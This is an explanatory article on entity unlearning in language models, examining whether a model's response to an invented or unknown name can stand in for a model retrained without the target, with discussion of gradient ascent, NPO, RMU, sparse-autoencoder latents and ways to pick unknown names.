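# Using unknown entities as a stand-in for the forgotten state in language model unlearning

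## What unlearning aims at and why the ideal result cannot be computed

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as though part of its training data had never been included. A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) by training on a huge body of text. The part to remove might be a few passages, a dangerous skill, or everything the model has learned about one person, book or company. Removing everything about one such entity is called entity unlearning, and the entity is the *target*.

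Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. *SoK*, a review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data when, for instance, they withdraw consent. It also cites Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which holds providers of general-purpose models to copyright law, and the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, by Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), describes a privacy case in which the chatbot Iruda drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. A company can delete a person's row from a database, but a language model stores that person's details in billions of weights, mixed in with everything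 else.

The full training data $D$ consists of the *forget set* $D_f$, which is the part to be removed, and the *retain set* $D \setminus D_f$, which is the rest. The *original model* has weights $\theta_{\text{orig}}$ from training on all of $D$. The *retrained model*, also called the oracle or gold model, is what the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. An *unlearned model* is the original model after an unlearning method has altered it.

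Unlearning an entity requires someone to decide which texts go into the forget set. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, include every training text that contains the target's name, and they concede that this misses texts that discuss the target without naming it. If the target is Stephen King, an article about the film of *The Shining* that never mentions him stays in the retain set, so even the ideal model, retrained without the forget set, can learn something about him. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, rate entity unlearning as significantly harder than removing given passages, partly because a method has to deal with the connections between entities.

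### Exact and relaxed unlearning

Training is partly random. Starting weights and the order of the data differ from run to run, so retraining yields a spread of possible models. Exact unlearning asks a method to reproduce that whole spread:

$$\mathcal{U}(\theta_{\text{orig}}, D_f) = \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm, $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearning algorithm, and the equality is between probability distributions over models. The formal definition of approximate unlearning relaxes this equality. For every set $T$ of models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in $T$ may be at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus $\delta$, and the same bound must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Setting $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives exact unlearning.

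Several groups working on language models use a looser criterion that ignores the weights and compares outputs:

$$\forall x \in D:\quad \Delta\big(f(x;\theta_{\text{unlearned}}),\, f(x;\theta_{\text{retrained}})\big) \ll 1$$

where $f$ gives the model's probabilities for what comes next after the text $x$ and $\Delta$ is some measure of distance. Because $x$ ranges over all the training data, this one line covers both halves of the job. On text about the target, the unlearned model should match a model that never read it. On everything else it should match a model that did.

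All of these conditions involve a comparison with the retrained model. To produce that model, a developer must repeat the entire training run, and Jang and colleagues stress that this must be done again each time another person asks for erasure. Qiu and colleagues add that outside auditors cannot retrain the model at all, because they have no access to the proprietary training data. A method called SISA partly avoids the problem. The developer splits the data into portions before training and saves checkpoints along the way, so that a deletion only requires retraining from a checkpoint saved before the deleted text was used. This guarantees removal, but it cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

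Researchers can make a retrained model at small scale. The TOFU benchmark consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune an existing model on all 200 authors (that is, train it a little further), then fine-tune another copy of the original model on only some of them, such as 180. This second copy serves as the retrained model for the 20 omitted authors, who make up the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and two GPUs. They measured *forget quality*, the p-value of a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models can be told apart on the forget set, and counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. No such second copy is available for knowledge a model acquired during pretraining, such as its knowledge of Stephen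 King.

### What methods do without the reference

*Gradient ascent* trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it. The loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, is small when the model gives a high probability $\pi_\theta$ to the text $y$ that followed $x$. Jang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to language models and found that a few updates could protect passages from extraction, with little damage elsewhere in the larger models they tried. But the loss has no upper bound, so gradient ascent can always raise it further. Cutting the probability of a true sentence from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the loss exactly as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy classifier that the push on an already forgotten example does not shrink. In their run on 1% of the TOFU authors, forget quality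 peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), the fix that Zhang and colleagues propose, comes from a method for training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half, and the text of the forget set plays that part:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

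where $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ a positive constant. Training minimizes this loss, and it cannot drop below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model's probability for the text falls below the original's. The brake is strong but it never quite locks: in the logistic-regression case that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the weights under gradient ascent move in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO they move with its logarithm. The floor also seems to be in the wrong place. The loss gets to zero only when the true text has probability zero, whereas a model that had never read about the target would presumably still give true statements about it the probability of a decent guess.

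*Representation misdirection* (RMU) works inside the model. As a language model processes text it computes, at each layer and for each token, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the *activation*. Each layer takes the activation from the layer below, adds information from earlier tokens (the attention step), adds the output of a small feed-forward network, and hands the sum upwards; the model reads its next-token probabilities off the top. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer $\ell$, draw a random unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ once, and train the model so that its activations on the forget set approach $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$:

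$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\big\|a_\ell(t;\theta) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\big\|a_\ell(t;\theta) - a_\ell(t;\theta_{\text{orig}})\big\|^2$$

where $a_\ell(t;\theta)$ is the activation at token $t$. The second term holds activations on other text where they were. It worked rather well on its own test. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in the model Zephyr-7B, where blind guessing gets 25%, and general knowledge slipped by one point.

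RMU does specify where the activations should go, but the choice is arbitrary. Nothing suggests that a model without knowledge of the target would put its activations at $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that the random vector lowers the model's confidence in every token it produces, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies, and that a larger $c$ could make the output more random still. If $c$ is smaller than the length of the activations, as it tends to be in middle and late layers, the forget term fails to converge. Someone therefore has to choose both $c$ and the layer, and both are still settings to tune in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026).

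### Where to stop

None of these objectives specifies when the model has forgotten enough. NPO comes closest, since its forget quality on TOFU rises to a plateau and stays there, but the height of the plateau depends on settings. Giving more weight to the retain set raised forget quality up to a point, then lowered it. Zhang and colleagues could see this only because TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison, and their main comparison plots each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. Nobody could find that epoch if the target were a real person. For gradient ascent, they describe the right stopping time as "highly instance-dependent".

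Jang and colleagues use a stopping rule that counts a passage as forgotten once the model reproduces it no better than it reproduces, on average, text it never saw in training. They measure how much of the passage the model completes from its opening and how often its top guess for the next token is right. The rule is sensible, and it already uses unseen text as the standard for not knowing. But it only sets an upper limit on how well the model can reproduce the passage, so a model that answers with gibberish also passes. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that gradient ascent met thresholds of this kind in the fewest epochs, while OPT models lost much of their dialogue ability.

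Another rule is to stop when unlearning does too much damage to the model's other knowledge. Yamashita and colleagues ran every method for up to 200 epochs and kept the last checkpoint before accuracy on questions about other entities fell by more than 10%. This limits the damage but doesn't test whether forgetting is complete. Under that rule, gradient ascent left Llama 3.1 8B still answering between 65.5% and 69.1% of the questions about the target, depending on the text used for unlearning, compared with 81.1% before.

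Unlearning that goes too far damages models in recognizable ways. After gradient ascent, models repeat words or produce nonsense. Models that learn to say "I don't know" about the target start saying it to commonsense questions. RMU can remove knowledge close to the target. After RMU, Zephyr-7B kept general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material, and Li and colleagues write that the method "unlearns too much". The worst case in their comparison is LLMU, an older method built partly on gradient ascent, which lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 7.33 to 1.00 on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation where 1 is the lowest mark. The model still answered 59.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, so a model can lose general ability without forgetting enough of the target.

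All of these are also failures by the standard of the retrained model, which would write fluently about a person it had never encountered. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their measurements: on the forget set, a moderate and stable distance from the original model is better than a large one. They cannot say how large that distance should be without the retrained model as a reference. If a model produces nonsense after only one name, it also creates a privacy problem, because an observer can tell whose data the developer tried to remove.

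### Asking about somebody who does not exist

Suppose a developer wants to know how a model would answer "Which novels did Stephen King write?" if it had been trained on no text about him. Training such a model is not feasible, so the developer asks the original model the same question about an invented novelist, such as Jaime Vasquez (a name Yamashita and colleagues use). Because Vasquez does not exist, the original model has seen no text about this novelist, and the developer can use its response as a guide to how a model with no knowledge of King would answer. The model might say it does not know, or it might confidently list imaginary titles. This test requires only one query and shows how this particular model handles an unfamiliar name. It also provides a stopping point for unlearning, which is when the model treats King as it treats Vasquez.

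The stand-in assumption is that the original model treats an unknown entity much as the retrained model would treat the target. Researchers relied on this idea before anyone stated it explicitly. In 2023, *Who's Harry Potter?*, by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, used name substitution to produce training text for a model that was to forget the books. In September 2025, Yamashita and colleagues at NTT defined forgetting as treating the target like an unknown entity, and compared activations instead of outputs. As far as they know, nobody had specified such a reference inside the model before. However, *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) credits Shen and colleagues with a related method, also from 2025, that uses questions about fictitious entities to redirect a model's activations.

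The reason to look at activations at all is that a model can stop saying something while the information remains in it, and an adversarial prompt may then bring it back. Activations are hard to read directly, however, because a single number in the vector tends to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation $a$ as a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero:

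$$z = \sigma(a W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad a \approx z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step encodes the activation, using a function $\sigma$ that sets weak entries to zero, and the second rebuilds it from the few latents that remain. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ so that the rebuilt vector stays close to the original while few latents are active. Ideally, each latent then corresponds to one thing a person could name, though real autoencoders achieve this to varying degrees. Javier Ferrando and colleagues found in 2024 that some latents fire mostly on entities the model knows and others mostly on entities it does not. Yamashita and colleagues use these *recognition latents* to compare a target with an invented person.

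## What the assumption says and when it would hold

Yamashita and colleagues state the stand-in assumption in terms of activations. Let $x$ be a text and $\phi(x)$ the same text with an unknown name in place of the target's, so that "Who is Harry Potter?" becomes "Who is Jaime Vasquez?" They assume that, for every text $x$ in the training data $D$,

$$a(x;\theta_{\text{retrained}}) \simeq a(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{orig}})$$

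where $a$ is the activation. In words, the retrained model's activation on a text about the target is close to the original model's activation on the same text about an unknown person. Since a developer can compute the right-hand side, Yamashita and colleagues put it where the retrained model used to stand, and the goal of unlearning becomes

$$\Delta\big(a(x;\theta_{\text{unlearned}}),\, a(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{orig}})\big) \ll 1$$

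again for every $x$ in $D$, with $\Delta$ a distance as before. The unlearned model reads "Harry Potter", the original model reads "Jaime Vasquez", and their activations should agree. A text that never mentions the target has nothing to replace, so there $\phi(x)=x$ and the unlearned model simply has to stay as the original was.

The assumption holds only if the two sides of the $\simeq$ sign are close. Yamashita and colleagues concede that the proxy "does not rigorously replicate a true out-of-distribution state of an oracle model". They add that other researchers use the same substitution, and that comparing activations through a sparse autoencoder mitigates the problem. Neither point shows that the two sides are close. Using the autoencoder changes how they measure the distance between the proxy and the retrained model, but the two could still be far apart.

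The formula is wrong for sentences where the name comes after the facts that identify the person. These models process text from left to right, so changing a name has no effect on the activations before it. For example, in "The author of *The Shining* is Stephen King", the original model has the same activation at "is" whichever name follows, and it predicts "Stephen". Under the formula, the unlearned model should still predict "Stephen" there, but a retrained model that had never seen the name could not. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem with "Germany is the birth country of", where the target's name is the answer. It notes that most Wikipedia sentences about a person begin with the name, so the problem is small for its training documents. The problem is larger when users ask questions that have the name as their answer.

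### The name gap and the model gap

How wrong could the stand-in be elsewhere? The breakdown below is not from Yamashita and colleagues or any other paper. It applies the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The detour here goes through the retrained model's response to the substitute name. Writing $f$ for a model's next-token probabilities and $d$ for a distance that obeys the inequality,

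$$d\big(f(x;\theta_{\text{retrained}}),\, f(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{orig}})\big) \;\le\; \underbrace{d\big(f(x;\theta_{\text{retrained}}),\, f(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{retrained}})\big)}_{\text{name gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{d\big(f(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{retrained}}),\, f(\phi(x);\theta_{\text{orig}})\big)}_{\text{model gap}}$$

The left-hand side is the error of the stand-in. The *name gap* is how differently the retrained model treats the two names. The *model gap* is how differently the retrained and original models treat the unknown name. Training cannot remove either gap, because an unlearned model that matched the stand-in perfectly would still have an error equal to the left-hand side.

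Liu and colleagues illustrate name substitution with "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", replacing the name of Wattenbach, a German historian, with "Paul Marston". Suppose the possible next words fall into three groups: Berlin, London and everything else. Dietmar Hollenbrock and all the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Model | Name in the sentence | Berlin | London | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
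| Retrained | Wilhelm Wattenbach (target) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Retrained | Paul Marston | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Original | Paul Marston | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Retrained | Dietmar Hollenbrock | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Original | Dietmar Hollenbrock | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. The distance between the target's row and the original model's row for Marston is $(0.18+0.13+0.05)/2 = 0.18$. The name gap of 0.18 accounts for nearly all of this, since the model gap is 0.01. With Hollenbrock as the substitute, the distance drops to $(0.03+0+0.03)/2 = 0.03$, made up of a name gap of 0.01 and a model gap of 0.02.

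Neither substitute gives away where Wattenbach was born, so a test that only looks for leaked facts would pass both. But a developer who trains towards Marston ends up with a model that expects one German historian to come from London and every other unfamiliar German to come from Berlin. That is a visible trace of the deletion. (Three groups of words are also a coarse measure. Splitting "other" into actual towns could only raise these distances, never lower them.)

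### What keeps the gaps small

Measuring either gap requires the retrained model, so nobody can do it for a real target. A developer can still ask what would have to be true for both gaps to be small.

The substitute has to be unseen in training. If "Paul Marston" were a well-known footballer, the retrained model would recall facts about him but none about the forgotten person, so its responses to the two names would differ. Being unseen is a matter of degree, since "Jaime" and "Vasquez" are both common in training text and only the pair is new. Liu and colleagues deliberately drop this condition. They substitute other people, such as Alan Turing, and average over several of them. Their justification is a causal argument that doesn't depend on the model being ignorant of the substitute.

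Because the parts of a name are familiar, they carry information, so the substitute must suggest the same things as the target. This was the problem with Marston. A name hints at language, sex and perhaps period, and the sentence around it hints at the type of thing named. A retrained model would use all these hints for the target, as anyone would on meeting a strange name. How a model treats an invented town therefore doesn't show how the retrained model would treat a forgotten novelist.

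The retrained model must also have no knowledge of the target, so no retained document may describe it. Selecting the forget set by name does not guarantee this, because descriptions that omit the name are retained. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the more general warning that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the knowledge. When that happens, the retrained model has some knowledge of the target but none of the unknown name, which produces the name gap. Matching the unknown name then removes more than retraining would. A person who has asked for erasure is unlikely to object, but it is still an error if the claim is that the model behaves as though retrained.

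The rest of the text must not identify the target. Consider "Stephen King, who wrote *The Shining*, was born in". After substitution, the original model reads "Jaime Vasquez, who wrote *The Shining*, was born in", and it may well give King's birthplace because the book alone identifies him. The retrained model was trained without most of the text that linked the book to the birthplace. The model gap is therefore large even though the substitute is a good one, and the stand-in teaches the fact that the developer wanted removed. This kind of identification from context is plausible, since in *ShadowBench* (2026) a model that had supposedly unlearned Elon Musk still named him while working through questions built around him.

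The target must have had little influence on the rest of the model. Removing every text that mentions a private citizen takes out a few pages, but doing the same for Stephen King also takes out reviews of other horror writers, bestseller lists and a good deal of film criticism. A model retrained without those texts would have learned less about all of those subjects, whereas the original model's response to Jaime Vasquez still reflects the full training set. When a text does not mention the target, $\phi(x)=x$ and the name gap is zero, so the entire error comes from this change in the rest of the model. The assumption is therefore safest for obscure targets, but the test cases in the literature tend to be famous.

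Last, both models must have had the same later fine-tuning, since that largely determines how a model responds to a name it does not recognize. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. One copy saw the true answer to every question, including unfamiliar ones that the base model could not answer. A second saw "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions. As new questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers, while the second more often said it did not know. A third copy saw the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned to questions at random, and its answers did not vary with how unfamiliar a question was.

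Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Models guessed when a right answer earned +2 and either a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3, but they abstained when abstaining earned 0. A blind guess among four options earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Two models with the same pretraining could therefore respond differently to "Who is Jaime Vasquez?", with one guessing and the other abstaining.

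The order of training matters too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, point out that the usual definition assumes that only the contents of the training data matter. They fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent cut the average log-probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. They prove for a simple linear model that such differences grow exponentially with the number of gradient-ascent steps, and conclude that methods that use only gradients from the forget set cannot reliably match the retrained model.

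This favours the stand-in, because the original model's response to an unknown name already reflects the order in which that model learned things. A method that trains towards this response therefore uses information that the methods in the proof lack. The proof does not rule out that such a method could reach the retrained model, though it may still fail to.

Even if all these conditions held, the model gap would not be zero, because two training runs on the same data produce different models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models that differ only in their random seed, using five seeds at each of several sizes. By the end of training, larger models agreed better, and the smallest never converged to a shared solution. Agreement was good on common words and function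 words such as "the". On rare words, it was worse at the end of training than at the start, when every model gave all tokens almost equal probability.

Surnames and birthplaces are mostly rare content words, so this floor is highest where entity unlearning needs precision. It is hard to say how high the floor is in a current model, because the largest model in the comparison had 410 million parameters, but the trend with size is encouraging. A stand-in whose error was no bigger than the difference between two retraining runs would be as good as anyone could ask for, because exact unlearning is defined by the whole distribution of runs.

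### Why activations are harder to compare

The Berlin example compared outputs, which has a clear meaning because "Berlin" is the same token for both models. Activations have no shared labels, since nothing in training makes the 500th number in one model's vector mean the same as the 500th number in another's.

Suppose one model has the activation $(3, 0)$ and its next layer reads the first number, while another has $(0, 3)$ and its next layer reads the second. Both pass on a 3. They behave identically, yet their activations are $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ apart. More generally, if the next layer applies weights $W$ to an activation $a$, one can multiply $a$ by any invertible matrix $R$ and undo it in the weights:

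$$(aR)(R^{-1}W) = aW$$

Other parts of a real transformer restrict which matrices $R$ will do, but consistently reordering the coordinates always works.

Taken literally, the formula that equates the retrained model's activation with the original's could therefore fail badly even if the two models agree on every answer. The model gap has this problem, and so does the justification for the whole method. The name gap does not, because it compares two activations within the retrained model. The method's practical criterion also avoids the problem, because the unlearned model starts from the original's weights, and brief further training should leave most of the coordinates unchanged.

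How much separately trained models have in common depends on what one counts. They share very few individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed and found that between 1 and 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked this share during training and found that it rose from under 5% at 100,000 steps to nearly 6% at 300,000. The same study reports that disabling all the *other* neurons, well over 90% of the total, changed the models' predictions only minimally, which is surprising. If this result holds up, separate training runs produce the same neurons where they matter most and differ in the rest.

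Models look more alike under measures that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is based on which inputs a model represents as similar, so rotating the vectors does not change the result. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) applied it to five pairs of BERT models with different seeds. By CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of its partner than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. By PWCCA, an alternative measure based on correlations, the same models looked quite dissimilar. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the pattern of CKA similarities between a model's own layers was nearly the same across three seeds. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs inherited layers from an earlier training stage and two models can have the same internal pattern without representing any given person alike.

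One repair would be to allow a translation between the models. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) examines the general question of whether an invertible map carries the representations of one BERT model onto those of another with a different initialization. The assumption would then be that the retrained model's activation, once translated, is close to the original model's.

A simpler repair is to make the claim relative to each model. The target's activation in the retrained model and the substitute's activation in the original model would each lie among that model's activations for unknown people. This doesn't require the two models to share coordinates, and it seems to be what Yamashita and colleagues have in mind when they describe forgetting as making the target indistinguishable from unknown entities. It is also a weaker claim, because a model can represent a German historian as unknown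 and still associate him with London.

### Two meanings of "forgotten"

So far, "forgotten" has meant behaving as the retrained model would. But many people who seek unlearning want the model to say plainly that it does not know.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, divide methods in roughly this way. *Untargeted* unlearning only requires that the model stop giving the forgotten content, in the hope of approximating the retrained model. *Targeted* unlearning trains the model to give a specified reply, such as "Sorry, I don't know". They doubt that the retrained model is a good goal, because nobody can predict how it would behave. On TOFU, where a retrained model exists, they had GPT-4o judge that model's replies about authors it had never seen, and GPT-4o classified the replies to 74% of the questions as hallucinations. When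 asked about the parents of one invented author, the model described the father as a renowned makeup artist, although he is a civil engineer in the benchmark. They worry that someone who had asked for erasure might sue over such an answer, or have to publish the true facts to correct it.

The 74% figure probably reflects TOFU's design more than retraining itself. The benchmark fine-tunes a model on detailed answers about people the base model has never heard of, the same treatment that made Kang and colleagues' models guess. If a developer had trained a chat model to admit ignorance, then retrained it the same way without the target, the retrained model would be much more likely to decline to answer. We can predict from a retrained model's fine-tuning data whether it will bluff or abstain, but not the content of its reply.

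*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines the other meaning as "honest ignorance": the model has lost the knowledge, acknowledges that it lacks it, and still answers everything else. Chen and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, say refusal is not enough, because a model can decline an open question and then pick the right answer from a list. Chen and colleagues also rule out a model that ranks the true answer last, because doing so reliably requires the knowledge that was supposed to be removed.

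Their own method has trouble meeting that last requirement. In one of their models, it cut multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten people from 49.17% to 1.67%. A model that had no training data about these people would have scored at about chance, which is far higher than 1.67% for any ordinary number of answer options. The unlearned model was either declining to choose or avoiding the right option.

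When an unknown entity stands in for the forgotten state, the target for unlearning is however the original model already responds to entities it doesn't know. Some models respond by admitting ignorance. Anthropic's researchers were surprised to find that their model Claude declines to answer by default. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in Gemma 2. Using autoencoders trained on the base model, before any chat training, the researchers found latents that indicate whether the model recognises an entity. They then used the same latents to control the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question about unknown people, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the known-entity latent made it invent facts about a non-existent basketball player, Wilson Brown, whom it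 would otherwise have declined to discuss.

Pretraining seems to teach the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training then seems to teach it how to respond to each. This gives the activation version an advantage, despite its trouble with coordinates, because a developer could move the target to the "unknown" side once and let the model reply as it does for unknown names in general.

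The two meanings differ when the original model makes up answers about entities it doesn't know. Liu and colleagues include not making up facts among their criteria for success, and they report that one setting of their method involves a tradeoff between closeness to the retrained model and meeting such criteria. If the original model makes up answers, a developer who wants honesty has to train the model to decline instead of matching its behavior on unknown entities. If the model then declines only for Stephen King and still invents careers for Jaime Vasquez and other people it doesn't know, the refusal reveals that information about King was deleted.

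## Choosing unknown entities and recording how the model treats them

To use Jaime Vasquez as a stand-in for Stephen King, a developer needs good reason to think the model's training data didn't mention anyone by that name, and a record of how the model responds to the name. Making up a name is not enough to meet either requirement. Researchers have drawn unknown entities from five sources, each with its own drawbacks.

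| Source | Example | What it controls | What it spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | Jaime Vasquez | There are no true facts to learn, and the developer chooses the name's language and sex | Real people may share the name, and a published list can enter later training data |
| Altered famous names | Michael Joordan | Only a letter or a word changes | The model may read the name as a misspelling and answer about the original |
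| Nonsense and odd-sounding names | Karvistan | A real namesake is very unlikely | The spelling alone marks the name as invented |
| Obscure real people | Leo Barnhorst | The name is natural, and there are true answers to mark against | The model may know a little, and its wrong answers are about a real person |
| Things newer than the model | Songs released after August 2024 | The dates rule out learning about them | Titles reuse old phrases, and the list expires with the next model |

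### Invented people

Unlearning researchers mostly use invented people. Yamashita and colleagues take their unknown names from TOFU's 200 invented authors and their known names from a large corpus such as Wikipedia. This is convenient, but the two lists differ in more than whether the model knows the names. Everyone in TOFU is an author, and GPT-4 made up the names. If the Wikipedia list includes footballers, towns and films, then a latent that activates on authors, or on the kind of name GPT-4 tends to invent, will look like a latent for unknown entities.

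Language models also repeat themselves when they make up names. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 invented actors in five languages and compares two ways of naming them. When the language model chose every detail, only 42% of the names in a sample of 50 Germans were distinct, so a developer averaging over those 50 people would be averaging over only 21 names. The highest share was 82%, for Spanish. When the names came from Faker, a software library that generates names for a given language, every name in every sample was distinct.

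A name generator can still produce the name of a real person. FAME's invented actor Monica Hughes shares her name with a Canadian author of science fiction for teenagers. Wilson Brown, the non-existent basketball player that Ferrando and colleagues asked about, has the same name as an American admiral of the Second World War. Such a match does little harm when the question specifies an actor or a player, but it makes "Who is Monica Hughes?" a bad question, because that question has a correct answer.

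Invented names also stop being unknown once models are trained on text that contains them. TOFU appeared in January 2024, so it cannot be in the training data of Llama 2, which Zhang and colleagues used and which came out in July 2023. Yamashita and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1's pretraining data, about a month before TOFU. Gemma 2 is less certain because Google released it in June 2024. The risk is probably small there, but it is much larger for a model trained in 2025 or 2026, after people had spent two years copying the dataset and quoting its invented writers in papers. Such a model might have learned about as much about Jaime Vasquez as about a minor real novelist, and training King's name towards his would then mean training towards a known person. The simplest remedy is to generate new names for each model and keep them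 private until the work is done.

### Altered and odd-sounding names

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate their findings with pairs such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan", or the film *12 Angry Men* and a non-existent *20 Angry Men*. In these examples, one latent fires on the real name and another on the altered one. Such pairs are good for showing that the model reacts to one specific name, because the rest of the sentence is identical. But they are poor stand-ins for the forgotten state, because people often misspell names and a sensible model should connect "Joordan" with Jordan, which a model that had forgotten Jordan could not do.

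Odd-sounding names have the opposite fault. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and matched them with questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier on the activations separated the two groups without error. However, the length of the name's input vector, which the model looks up before it computes anything, separated them with 83% accuracy. Much of the difference may therefore come from how the names are spelled.

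Galeone and colleagues also wrote harder questions about invented things that sound real, such as the Treaty of Valmora. One technique made the model refuse 73% of questions about obvious inventions like Karvistan, but only 60% of the harder ones. King's substitute should look like an ordinary person's name, so results on names like Karvistan could easily overstate how clearly the model would mark it as unknown.

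### Obscure people and new releases

Leo Barnhorst, an American professional basketball player around 1950, is an unknown entity for Gemma 2 2B. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version where he was born, it answered Berlin, Germany, presumably because of his surname. Real but unknown names like his let a developer check whether an apparent difference in how the model treats known and unknown people is only a difference between real and invented spellings.

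Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran that check on four Polish models of the Bielik family. The test used athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's activity was on a few neurons at the end of the question, before the model answered. The measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a random known entity scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00 for famous against invented names and 0.96 to 1.00 for famous against obscure real names, where invented spelling cannot explain the separation.

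A player unknown to a 2-billion-parameter model may be familiar to one ten times larger, so researchers have to recheck a list of obscure people for every model.

New releases avoid that problem because they came out after the model's training data was collected. This approach works better for songs and films than for people, because a novelist who publishes a first book next year has probably been on the internet for decades.

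### Checking that a name is unknown

The most direct check is to search the training data, which is possible for the few models whose developers publish it, such as Ai2's OLMo. For Llama and Gemma, the best substitute is to search Wikipedia and public web collections. Finding a name in a relevant document rules it out as unknown, but finding nothing proves little, because the companies also train on text that outsiders can't search. In a second study, Brzezinka (2026, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*) screened 240 invented Polish names this way, looking for a page under each exact name and then running a full-text search.

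The next step is to ask the model for several facts about the person, since it could guess a single answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Asking the model whether it knows the person doesn't work well. When they tried "Are you sure you know" followed by the name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards yes even for entities it knew nothing about.

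How much luck gets past this rule? Let $p$ be the chance that a model with no knowledge of the entity still gets an attribute right, and suppose that the guesses are independent. With $k$ attributes,

$$P(\text{all wrong}) = (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{at least two right}) = 1-(1-p)^k-kp(1-p)^{k-1}$$

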